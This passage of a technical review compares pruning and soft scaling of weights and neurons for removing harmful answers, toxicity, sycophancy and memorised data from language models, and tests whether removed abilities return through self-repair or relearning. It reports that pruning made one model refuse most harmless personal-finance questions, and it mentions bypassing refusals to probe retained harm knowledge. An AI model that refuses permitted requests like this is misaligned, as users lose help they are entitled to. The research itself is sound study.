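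Pruning also made the models much more cautious, which the benchmarks did not detect. Orgad and colleagues asked harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 per cent to 70.1 per cent. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the 14-billion-parameter version began with an apology 73 per cent of the time, which it had never done before pruning. Both Llama and this Qwen model also refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful. They could still give fairly good explanations when the refusals were bypassed, so pruning had not removed their understanding of harm. A company would have to deal with the refusals before using such a model to moderate content.

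### Separate weights, connected abilities

The study also included attempts to remove three related abilities one at a time: refusing harmful requests, explaining why they are harmful, and detecting them. The sets of weights for these abilities and for harmful answers hardly overlapped. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one of the sets, was always below 0.033, so two sets of equal size would share less than 6.4 per cent of their weights.

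Pruning one ability also affected others. Removing the weights for explanation from Qwen2.5-14B raised its harm score from 0.17 to 0.51 in a test that bypassed refusals. The same kind of edit made Llama's answers about harmful subjects incoherent but left its answers to trivia questions almost unchanged. Removing Llama's refusals lowered the quality of its explanations from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 5 and raised the share of harmless requests it labelled as harmful from 2 to 39 per cent.

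This is a reason to be cautious about using overlap between sets of weights to predict side effects. Two abilities can use the same path through a network even when the ranking selects different weights along it for each. Zeroing either set of weights would then harm both abilities. Orgad and colleagues leave the cause of these effects open.

The researchers could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without also destroying its factual accuracy and the coherence of its answers. All three declined together as they zeroed more weights, and eventually collapsed.

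They count Qwen2.5-14B as a success, but its results are less convincing. When asked whether requests were harmful, the pruned model almost always answered "no", even for harmful requests. Its average on the reasoning tests also fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Several of those tests appear to use yes-or-no or other two-choice questions. The edit may have biased the model towards "no", which would lower its scores on both the harm questions and the reasoning tests without removing its ability to recognise harm.

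### Would halving the same weights work better?

None of these three studies tried a β between 0 and 1 on the weights or neurons it selected. The closest was a small test in which Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for zeroed attention neurons by adding back their average contribution as a constant, but this did not work well.

For sycophancy, there is little reason to expect halving the weights to do better than zeroing them on the standard benchmarks, because zeroing did almost no damage there. Zeroing does more harm by losing useful corrections, but the quadratic rule gives no reason to think halving would help much with that. The rule requires a slope of zero on the ability being protected, whereas a model's tendency to accept corrections is not at a minimum, and some of the same weights support it. If both effects are roughly proportional to the strength of the edit, halving the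 weights would save half of the useful corrections that zeroing loses and give up half of the reduction in sycophancy.

Harmful answers are a less clear case, because zeroing the weights did measurable damage that a softer edit might avoid. But an experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests that a softer edit could lose most of its effect. They zeroed the selected weights only in the first half of the layers, and then only in the second half.

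| Harm score in the harshest test | First half zeroed | Second half zeroed | All zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the weights in either half of the layers alone had little effect, given that the unedited model scored 0.64 in a similar test. Zeroing both halves reduced the score to 0.13. The case for soft edits assumes that a weaker edit has a proportionally weaker effect on the target, but here half of the edit had almost no effect. This suggests that the model can compensate for partial damage to this ability, so halving the weights might not remove it. The result doesn't settle the question, because halving every weight is different from zeroing half of them. The pattern is also not general, since the first half of the layers accounted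 for most of the effect in Llama.

### How large the set can get

The case for zeroing depends on the set being small. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed much larger shares of four Qwen2.5 models that specialise in maths or code. They scored each feed-forward neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on reading questions and everyday conversation, divided by its standard deviation. They removed the same share of neurons from every layer, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores. Removing a neuron has the same effect as setting β to zero, and they did not try any softer edit.

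When they started with the neurons most specific to the task, the models came close to failure at about 5 per cent and collapsed completely at around 10 per cent. Accuracy on the speciality fell to zero, and the answers were often nonsense. Starting from the other end gave a gradual decline:

| Least task-specific neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
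| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

The collapse at 10 per cent is a success for someone who wants to remove maths from a model, if its other skills survive. Siam and colleagues report that the models' answers to reading questions and conversation stayed fairly stable. However, they measured this by how similar the pruned model's text was to the original's, and similarity can stay high when a fluent answer gets a fact wrong. They did not test any other skill, so the result shows that some neurons matter far more than others to maths or code, but not that removing a tenth of the network is safe.

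The gradual decline is better evidence about size. Removing even the neurons that the score marks as least relevant did harm. One reason is that the score is relative, so a neuron that is very active on maths but even more active on conversation ranks near the bottom, although maths may depend on it. The smallest code model lost 15 points when the first 5 per cent of neurons were removed. The larger maths model kept most of its accuracy for longer, but it increasingly failed to stop writing after giving its answer. It did this in 17 per cent of responses with 15 per cent of the neurons removed, and in nearly all responses with 30 per cent removed.

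The smallest of these cuts removes 5 per cent of the feed-forward neurons from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. This deletes about 300 million weights, about 300,000 times as many as Shapira and colleagues zeroed in the sycophancy study.

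## Setting a separate strength for every neuron under a limit on damage

Most of the edits so far apply the same β to every selected part of a network. Selective Synaptic Dampening and AurA give each part its own β, but neither limits the total damage. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced CANS (Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering), which treats the choice of β as an optimisation problem. It sets a limit on damage and finds the β values for all feed-forward neurons that change the target behaviour most within that limit. The solution is a short formula in which β = 0 is not a special case.

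### The gain and the cost of changing one neuron

The formula uses two numbers for each neuron. The first, g, estimates the gain as the slope of the target behaviour with respect to the neuron's β at β = 1. A behaviour such as refusing harmful requests can't be differentiated directly, so Wu and colleagues use the log-probability of certain words in responses the model itself wrote. For safety, they collected 256 refusals and marked the first refusal phrase in each, such as "not ethical", as words to make more likely. For toxicity, they marked the offensive words in 500 toxic completions as words to make less likely. For false answers, they marked the key words in 133 true answers from one model and 108 from another as words to make more likely.

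By the chain rule, g is the neuron's value times the gradient with respect to that value, summed over all positions in the text and averaged over the examples. This is the weight-times-gradient score applied to neurons, with its sign kept. Turning the neuron down helps when g is negative, and turning it up helps when g is positive.

The second number, F, estimates the damage from changing a neuron's strength. The researchers give the unedited model passages of Wikipedia text and have it write four continuations of each, up to 64 tokens long. From these continuations they compute the diagonal Fisher information with respect to β, so ½F(β − 1)² approximates the KL divergence that moving β away from 1 would cause. Unlike the ordinary Fisher score for a weight, F already reflects the size of the neuron's output.

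### Spending a damage budget

Write Δ for β − 1 and ε for the budget. The problem is then

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_j g_j\Delta_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j\Delta_j^2\le\varepsilon$$

A slightly larger Δ for neuron j adds to the gain at rate $g_j$ and to the cost at rate $F_j\Delta_j$. At the best solution, every neuron must give the same gain per unit of extra cost, or it would pay to shift some of the budget from one to another. So $g_j/(F_j\Delta_j)$ is the same for all neurons, which means that $\Delta_j$ is proportional to $g_j/F_j$. Choosing the constant so that the edit uses up the whole budget gives

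$$\beta_j=1+c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}$$

Suppose two neurons both have g = −0.4, with F = 4 for the first and F = 1 for the second, and the limit on damage is 0.02. The sum under the root is 0.16/4 + 0.16/1 = 0.2, so c = √(0.04/0.2) = 0.447. The first neuron changes by 0.447 × (−0.1) = −0.045 and the second by 0.447 × (−0.4) = −0.179. The damage is ½(4 × 0.045² + 1 × 0.179²) = 0.02, which equals the limit. The table compares these changes with other choices under the same limit.

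| Edit | First β | Second β | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | 0.955 | 0.821 | 0.089 |
| Change only the cheaper neuron | 1 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Same β for both | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.072 |

Zeroing the cheaper neuron would cost 0.5, which is 25 times the budget.

The largest possible gain is √(2ε Σg²/F), so doubling the gain requires a damage limit ε four times as large. Every neuron with a non-zero g adds to the sum, which is why CANS edits all of them instead of selecting a few. This extends the earlier argument for spreading an edit over many units to units that differ in how useful they are to edit and how much damage editing them does.

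In practice, Wu and colleagues add a constant λ, equal to the median F, to every F. Without it, a neuron with an F close to zero would get an enormous change. It also makes the changes less sensitive to F than they would be under the original formula. For the half of the neurons with the lowest F, F + λ lies between λ and 2λ, so their changes depend mostly on g.

The formula also ignores interactions between neurons, which looked like the weakest point in the case for soft edits. Wu and colleagues tested this by scaling groups of 8,000 neurons down by half. Almost all the predicted changes, for both the target words and the KL divergence, were within 20 per cent of the measured ones. Interactions seem to matter little for groups of that size at β = 0.5, but the test did not cover β = 0.

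### Results on three behaviours

Each cell below gives the percentage of unwanted output, followed by general capability, measured as the average score on MMLU, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning problems). The last column shows a simpler edit that ignores F and changes the neurons with the largest gains, all by the same factor.

| Task and model | Original | CANS | Gain only |
|---|---|---|---|
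| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.50 / 74.48 | 1.75 / 73.37 | 1.50 / 71.55 |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.00 / 68.87 | 1.00 / 65.31 | 1.25 / 60.31 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.17 / 74.48 | 1.00 / 74.96 | 4.33 / 72.77 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.33 / 36.48 | 16.50 / 37.89 | 17.00 / 36.15 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.50 / 74.79 | 29.75 / 74.90 | 30.00 / 74.39 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.75 / 73.07 | 0.75 / 73.01 | 3.25 / 68.77 |

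On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, fell from 15.50 to 1.75 per cent, while average capability fell by 1.11 points. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion out of 25, the measure used in the AurA experiments, fell from 19.17 to 1.00 per cent with no loss of capability. On the same model, AurA reduced this share only to 10.83 per cent and lowered capability by 1.48 points.

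Each of the three capability tests has about 550 questions. If 5 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the average across the three tests would be about 0.55 points, so Qwen's loss of 1.11 points could be partly noise. Llama-3's loss of 3.56 points is too large to be explained by such noise. Two of the tests require written answers, which makes the small losses more convincing than they would be on multiple-choice tests alone.

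The comparison with the gain-only edit suggests that the damage estimate is useful. At nearly the same rate of harmful answers, Llama-3 lost 8.56 points with the gain-only edit and 3.56 with CANS. But the estimate may not explain the whole gap, because the gain-only edit also changes a fixed 1,000 or 8,000 neurons by the same factor, while CANS changes every neuron by a different amount.

CANS also beat fine-tuning on most of these tasks, but that comparison is less fair. Wu and colleagues stopped each fine-tuning run once its capability or unwanted output fell below that of CANS, or after 30 passes through the data. On Qwen's harmful requests, fine-tuning ran for all 30 passes with almost no loss of capability, but 8.00 per cent of attacks still succeeded. A higher learning rate or longer training might have let it match CANS.

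Two of the successes are also narrower than they appear from the percentages. The harmful requests were direct, with no attempt to get around a refusal. The test of false answers scores only whether an answer is true. The examples the edit makes more likely include "I don't know", so some of Llama-3.1's fall from 17.75 to 0.75 per cent may come from the model declining to answer more often.

### The same neurons at five strengths

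Wu and colleagues applied one of the baselines, H-Neurons, to all three behaviours and tested four values of β on the same set of neurons. Most studies of soft and hard edits lack such a test. H-Neurons, which Gao and colleagues developed in 2025, trains a simple classifier to recognise false answers from neuron activity and turns down the neurons that indicate them. The cells again show unwanted output and capability.

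| β | False answers, Llama-3.1-8B (68 neurons) | Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B (193 neurons) | Toxic text, Llama-2-7B (125 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.75 / 73.07 | 14.00 / 68.87 | 37.33 / 36.48 |
| 0.75 | 12.00 / 71.46 | 13.25 / 68.26 | 37.50 / 36.76 |
| 0.5 | 6.75 / 68.35 | 12.25 / 66.91 | 35.67 / 35.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 / 64.69 | 10.25 / 65.88 | 32.33 / 34.89 |
| 0 | 0.25 / 55.65 | 8.25 / 63.64 | 36.33 / 21.82 |

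On false answers, halving the neurons gave 63 per cent of the effect of zeroing them and 27 per cent of the damage. The quadratic rule predicts 50 and 25 per cent, so it fits well. On harmful requests, halving gave 30 per cent of the effect and 37 per cent of the damage, so halving had no advantage. On toxic text, the last step, from 0.25 to zero, lowered capability by 13 points and made the model more toxic again, much as zeroing too many neurons did in MPT-7B.

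In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, zeroing gave this method's lowest rates of toxic text (16.83 per cent) and false answers (28.50 per cent) with little or no loss of capability, though neither rate was much below the original model's.

Two of the edits left the same share of false answers, 3.25 per cent, but did different amounts of damage. Turning 68 neurons down to β = 0.25 lowered capability by 8.4 points, while the gain-only edit, which turned 1,000 neurons up by half, lowered it by 4.3 points. The gentler change to more neurons therefore did about half the damage, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two edits use different neurons.

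### Amplified neurons and clipped factors

CANS turns a neuron up whenever its g is positive. AurA can't do this, which is a drawback because the study of DPO showed that some neurons already reduce toxicity. The cost formula treats raising β by 0.3 the same as lowering it by 0.3, so a method that only turns neurons down misses part of the gain available under the same limit. Amplification also makes CANS less of a removal method, because strengthening refusals can leave the ability to write the harmful answer intact.

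For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues clip every β to the range from 0.25 to 1.75, which keeps it positive and limits how far it moves from 1. Without clipping, at the largest budgets on Qwen3-4B, the formula would have changed some neuron's β by as much as 20.57 for safety and 42.25 for toxicity. The toxicity change would multiply a neuron by about 43 or −41. But g and F are a slope and a curvature measured at β = 1, and there is no reason to expect them to describe the effect of such large changes. The formula can also make β negative, which reverses the neuron's effect on later layers.

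At most 0.352 per cent of the neurons reach the limits on β in any setting, so the approximation rarely produces implausible changes. These neurons may still account for much of the allowed damage, since predicted damage grows with the square of the change. At the same F, a change of 20.57 adds about 750 times as much predicted damage as a change of 0.75. Clipping can only reduce the predicted damage, which leaves the total below the allowed amount. The clipped factors are still the best choice for that smaller total, given the limits on β.

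A much larger budget can do little extra damage to capability. On Qwen's harmful requests, a budget of about 0.021 reduced attack success from 15.50 to 10.00 per cent. A budget of 1.67, about 80 times as large, reduced it to 1.75 per cent and lowered capability by only another 0.68 points. Even this larger budget is small per token, because it covers a whole continuation of up to 64 tokens.

### Scaling a subtraction instead of a weight

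Soft and hard choices also arise for edits that don't push weights towards zero. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, start from an earlier technique for making a model forget certain people. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on facts about those people alone, records how far each weight moved, and subtracts that movement from the model that knows about everyone. This often removes too much. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each weight's subtraction by its own factor

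$$m=\frac{|g_f|^\tau}{|g_f|^\tau+|g_r|^\tau}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the slopes of the loss on the forget and retain sets. The factor applies to the edit and so runs in the opposite direction to β. At m = 0 the weight keeps its value, and at m = 1 the subtraction applies in full.

The exponent τ controls how close the rule is to a yes-or-no choice. If $g_f$ is three times $g_r$, m is 0.5 at τ = 0, 0.75 at τ = 1, 0.9 at τ = 2 and 0.9998 at τ = 8. Cai and colleagues recommend τ = 1 or 2. They call the τ = 2 version a Fisher method, but it squares the average slope instead of averaging the squared slopes. Lanyon and colleagues found the same error in the code for Selective Synaptic Dampening.

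They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The table shows the extraction strength of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when it had to forget 1 or 10 per cent of the data. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word when given the beginning.

| Edit | 1%: forgotten authors | 1%: other authors | 10%: forgotten authors | 10%: other authors |
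|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.737 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Full subtraction | 0.081 | 0.358 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| "Pruning" | 0.081 | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.136 |
| Half of every subtraction (τ = 0) | 0.116 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| τ = 1 | 0.075 | 0.551 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| τ = 2 | 0.085 | 0.600 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| τ = 8 | 0.276 | 0.700 | 0.138 | 0.493 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.069 | 0.751 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

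Cai and colleagues report that pruning does well at 1 per cent and much worse at 5 and 10 per cent. Their "pruning" leaves out the smallest entries of the subtraction and applies the others in full. It sets none of the model's weights to zero, so its failure is not evidence against hard edits. Its results match those of full subtraction to three decimal places at 1 per cent and stay close at 5 and 10 per cent. It fails at those two levels because full subtraction fails, and leaving out the smallest changes hardly alters the edit.

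The rows for different values of τ are a better test. With 10 per cent to forget, τ = 2 and halving every subtraction give almost the same trade-off, so nearly all the improvement over full subtraction comes from making the edit weaker. Tailoring the factor to each weight helps more with 1 per cent to forget, where τ = 2 reduces what remains of the forgotten authors from 0.116 to 0.085 with almost no damage to the others.

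The nearly binary rule, τ = 8, best protects what the model knows about the other authors but leaves the most knowledge of the forgotten ones. Cai and colleagues want untraining, and their main score compares the edited model with a retrained one. On this score, where 0 is a perfect match, τ = 8 gets −9.80 in the 10 per cent task and τ = 1 gets −1.11. But τ = 8 still removes 88 per cent of the excess extraction strength on the forgotten authors, and it keeps nearly twice as much about the others as τ = 1 does. It may be the better rule for someone who can accept partial forgetting.

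All these edits do a lot of damage to the small model. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama was edited with τ = 1 to forget 5 per cent of the data, its extraction strength was 0.164 on the forgotten authors and fell from 0.992 to 0.882 on the others.

### Learning the factors by training

CANS computes its factors in one step from measurements at β = 1. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a factor between 0 and 1 for every feed-forward neuron, leaving the model's weights frozen. The factors are trained to raise the loss on the passages to be forgotten, keep the output unchanged on similar passages, and leave as many neurons as possible unchanged. A second language model, BERT, produces the similar passages by replacing words in the originals one at a time. These passages share the grammar of the originals but not the private details, so keeping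 the output unchanged on them protects neurons that handle language in general.

After 100 training steps, about 1 per cent of the neurons have low factors, which the NeuMuter method uses as β. Hou and colleagues chose not to zero these neurons because they are also active on unrelated text.

The tests of NeuMuter used GPT-Neo models, which had memorised the passages word for word. Each method ran until the model did no better on 32 such passages than on text it had never seen, so the table compares the methods at roughly equal suppression. It gives the average perplexity on two collections of ordinary text.

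| Method | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMuter | 39.17 | 17.92 | 16.52 |
| Zeroing neurons chosen by gradients | 200.85 | 246.38 | 341.15 |
| Training to raise the loss on the passages | 638.23 | 7.1 million | 5.2 million |

The gap between the first two rows is huge, but it doesn't show that soft factors are better than zeros, because the two methods also select neurons differently. The zeroing method looks for neurons linked to particular words and has no protection for general language. Hou and colleagues did not zero the neurons that NeuMuter had selected. Their training also uses a distribution designed to push each factor towards exactly 0 or 1, so the learned edit may be closer to hard pruning than its description suggests.

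Many of the selected neurons were also unnecessary. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, applying the factors in the first 10 blocks reduced memorisation by only 2.26 per cent, while applying them in later blocks reduced it by 55.03 per cent. Editing 8 blocks instead of all of them made the model forget the passages slightly better and raised accuracy on other tasks by 0.16 per cent.

### Predicting a safe strength from the weights alone

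CANS needs sample text to estimate the damage. At the ICML conference in 2026, Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, proposed a limit that needs none. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The strength of a piece is called a singular value. Noël's edit shrinks the strongest piece or pieces of one feed-forward matrix, in a single layer. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), computed from each layer's singular values, picks the layer and limits the strength α of the edit:

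$$|\alpha|\ll\frac{1}{\text{SNR}}$$

With a ratio of 5, α would have to be well below 0.2. The rule gives only the order of magnitude of the limit, but one can apply it before running the model.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that the edit reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Strengthening the same direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. As predicted from the singular values, the edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, because no single direction carried the behaviour.

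These reductions are much larger than the roughly 20 points that Shapira and colleagues got on their basic test by zeroing 1,000 weights, but the tests differ. Noël's test makes the model choose between given answers, so a damaged model that picks at random can also look less sycophantic. It is also unclear whether the largest reductions stay within the safe range. Noël found that aggressive compression has nonlinear effects on capability, and the model he singled out for becoming both less sycophantic and better at reasoning is the small Gemma-4-E2B.

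Other evidence suggests sycophancy is harder to isolate. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identified directions in models' activations associated with different kinds of sycophancy. Adding these directions to neutral runs reproduced 98 per cent of the behavioural shift for one kind and 86 per cent for another. Removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7 per cent, apparently because other directions also carry the same information. Noël edited weights and chose the directions differently, so this result doesn't refute Noël's. But if several directions carry the information behind a behaviour, scaling down only one of them won't remove the behaviour, even with β set to zero.

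## Whether the capability is gone or only quieter

A model can fail every test of a capability and still contain most of what the capability requires. The main objection to down-scaling is that it leaves a neuron's information in place. Zeroing removes a neuron's contribution completely, but other parts of the network may take over its function, either immediately or after further training.

### Which weights further training can restore

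Consider a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Its value is h = σ(w·x + b), and it adds hv to the output of its block. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output, the slopes with respect to the neuron's own weights are

$$\text{for } v:\ h\,\delta\qquad\qquad\text{for } w:\ (v\cdot\delta)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)\,x$$

Gradient descent can change a weight only if the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is not zero. The table compares four edits for the same δ, with GELU as the activation function.

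| Edit | Slope for the outgoing weights | Slope for the incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights halved | Unchanged | Halved |
| Outgoing weights zeroed | Unchanged | Zero until the outgoing weights move |
| Incoming weights and bias zeroed | Zero until the incoming weights move | Not zero |
| All of them zeroed | Zero | Zero |

Halving a neuron's outgoing weights preserves their relative sizes, so training has to recover only one common factor. If those weights are set to zero, training has to find a separate value for each, 2,048 of them in Llama-3.2-1B. But the neuron still detects the same thing, which gives training a good start. Zeroing all of the neuron's parameters is permanent, because each parameter's gradient then contains a factor that is zero and stays zero. Pochinkov and Schoots delete neurons this way, so training cannot restore them.

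Zeroing individual weights gives no such protection. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, whatever the weight's own value, so further training can restore the 1,000 weights that the sycophancy study set to zero.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments on removing abilities. Almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but further training usually brought it back down quickly. Changing the weights in the first matrix of each feed-forward block worked best. Sondej and colleagues suggest this is because only these weights can switch a neuron off, and an inactive neuron gets no gradient.

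However, an inactive neuron may still have its outgoing weights, and a change in an earlier layer could switch it on again. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves many circuits dormant and out of reach of further unlearning. Their method therefore computes its updates on a copy of the model that has relearned the target, and skips every update that would raise the loss on the retain set. They report a 40 per cent improvement over the best earlier method, in models of up to about a billion parameters.

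### Compensation without any training

A network can also compensate for an edit while its other weights stay fixed, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model. In the test, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model must supply the name "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that write the right name to the output, along with eight backup heads. The paper measures the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

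The three main heads directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but zeroing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so about half of the heads' compensation came from outside the known backup group. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, twice the loss from zeroing the main heads alone.

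They also scaled the three main heads down in steps.

| β for the main heads | Margin | Output of backup heads, relative to normal | Output of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 0.25 | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 0 | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 |

Compensation starts with the first small reduction and grows almost in proportion to the strength of the edit, so neither a gentle edit nor zeroing avoids it. Scaling the main heads by 0.5 produced 63 per cent of the loss in margin that zeroing them did, and the last step, from 0.25 to 0, added the least.

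Normalisation can scale up what remains, but this explains only a small part of the backup heads' growth in importance. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the heads kept about 80 per cent of that growth.

Self-repair is a problem for importance scores, which researchers usually compute on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose the output is

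$$z = z_{base} + \left[\beta + (1-\beta)\,a\right]u$$

where β is the strength of the main part, a is the activity of the backup (normally 1), and u is the answer that both can supply. At β = 1 the backup has no effect on the output, and its slope is zero too, so it looks exactly like a useless component. At β = 0 it supplies the whole answer. They consider only these two cases, but the formula also covers the values between them. At β = 0.5 the backup already has half its full effect, so turning the main part down might be enough to find it.

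In GPT-2-small, heads can be ranked by how much the effect of removing each one grows once the main heads are gone. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for zeroing heads one at a time in the intact model. Choosing all the targets in one pass will therefore tend to miss backups. Recomputing the scores after every cut, as Pochinkov and Schoots do, at least makes it possible to detect them. It is unclear how far this generalises. On other mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect only weakly predicted how much repair the head did, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

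### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) published an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained small language models to label names in text, then zeroed the half of the neurons most associated with place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915. The concept had moved to earlier layers, and often to neurons that had responded to words of similar meaning before the pruning.

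The speed of this recovery is limited evidence that the knowledge survived, because the original training on this task took only three passes. A model that had lost everything about place names might have recovered nearly as fast. The choice of neurons may not have mattered much. In DistilGPT2, zeroing a random half of the neurons did more damage than zeroing the place-name half, and the model still recovered fully within eight passes.

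A better test compares how quickly the edited model and a model that never had the ability learn it. If the edited model learns faster, the edit left behind something that helps with relearning.

### Which weights move, and how far

*Distance Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, includes this comparison while asking what makes an edit hard to reverse. It uses random noise as a counterexample to earlier work, which had suggested that an edit resists relearning better the further it moves the weights. Adding noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct moved them nearly as far as the paper's own pruning method did. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and it did not rise after further training. Judged by distance, the edit looks robust, but the model had almost nothing to relearn.

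The paper instead measures where the edit falls. It starts from the ratio score described earlier, $|W_{ij}|\,n^F_j/(n^R_j+\epsilon)$, which is high for weights that matter more to the forget set. Call the full set of these scores $\mathcal{F}$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the same scores with the two activation norms swapped. If ΔW² holds the squared change in each weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

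$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},\Delta W^2)-\cos(\mathcal{R},\Delta W^2)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of non-negative numbers are proportional and 0 when no position is non-zero in both. FRAG is high when the largest changes are to weights that the network uses for the forget set but not for the retain set.

The slope for each weight is again $\delta_i x_j$. If input channel j is inactive on retained text, the slope is zero, so further training on that text can't change the channel's weights and an edit to them survives. This argument is weaker if the further training includes forgotten examples, because they activate the channel.

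The paper tested FRAG on 30 models edited to forget invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then retrained on both forgotten and retained examples to recover the knowledge. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by the paper's own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. So the location of an edit predicts relearning better than its size does. But according to the paper, FRAG mostly distinguishes selective edits from methods that change all the weights a little, and is much worse at ranking those methods against each other.

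FRAG can't help in choosing β, though. If all the chosen weights have the same β, every squared change contains the factor (1−β)². Cosine similarity ignores common factors, so halving a set of weights gives exactly the same FRAG as zeroing it. The score is the same even at β = 0.99, where the edit does almost nothing.

### Pruning for resistance to relearning

The paper's pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning, ranks the weights in each row in three ways and combines the ranks:

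$$S_{ij}=\text{rank}(\mathcal{F}_{ij})-p\,\text{rank}(\mathcal{R}_{ij})+\lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

Larger values get larger ranks, p sets the penalty for changing weights that matter for the retain set, and λ gives large weights more priority so that the edit has an effect. The method's main setting zeroes the top 3 per cent of weights in each row of the feed-forward blocks. That is about 24 million weights in Llama-3.2-1B, roughly 24,000 times as many as the sycophancy study removed from a much larger model.

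The table shows this model's extraction strength after it had to forget 10 per cent of the authors and was then trained on forgotten and retained examples together. NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do.

| Method | Utility after the edit | Extraction strength after the edit | After 1 pass of training | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
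|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |

RMU suppressed the knowledge most thoroughly, but the model also relearned it fastest after RMU, so a low score straight after an edit is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Of the three edits, pruning slowed relearning the most. But after ten passes, the pruned model had recovered far more than the model never trained on the authors had learned, even though both started from the same extraction strength. Something in the pruned network evidently made relearning easier.

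Pruning also reduced utility much more than the other two methods did. Its lead over NPO after one pass is small, and a weaker model might relearn more slowly anyway. The paper addresses this for RMU by comparing models of similar utility, where the pruned models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less. The advantage over Selective Pruning, the older method that zeroes whole neurons, depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, at nearly equal utility, extraction strength after one pass was 0.201 for the new method and 0.237 for the old one. In the 3B model, it was 0.195 for the new method, which had slightly lower utility, and 0.443 for the old one.

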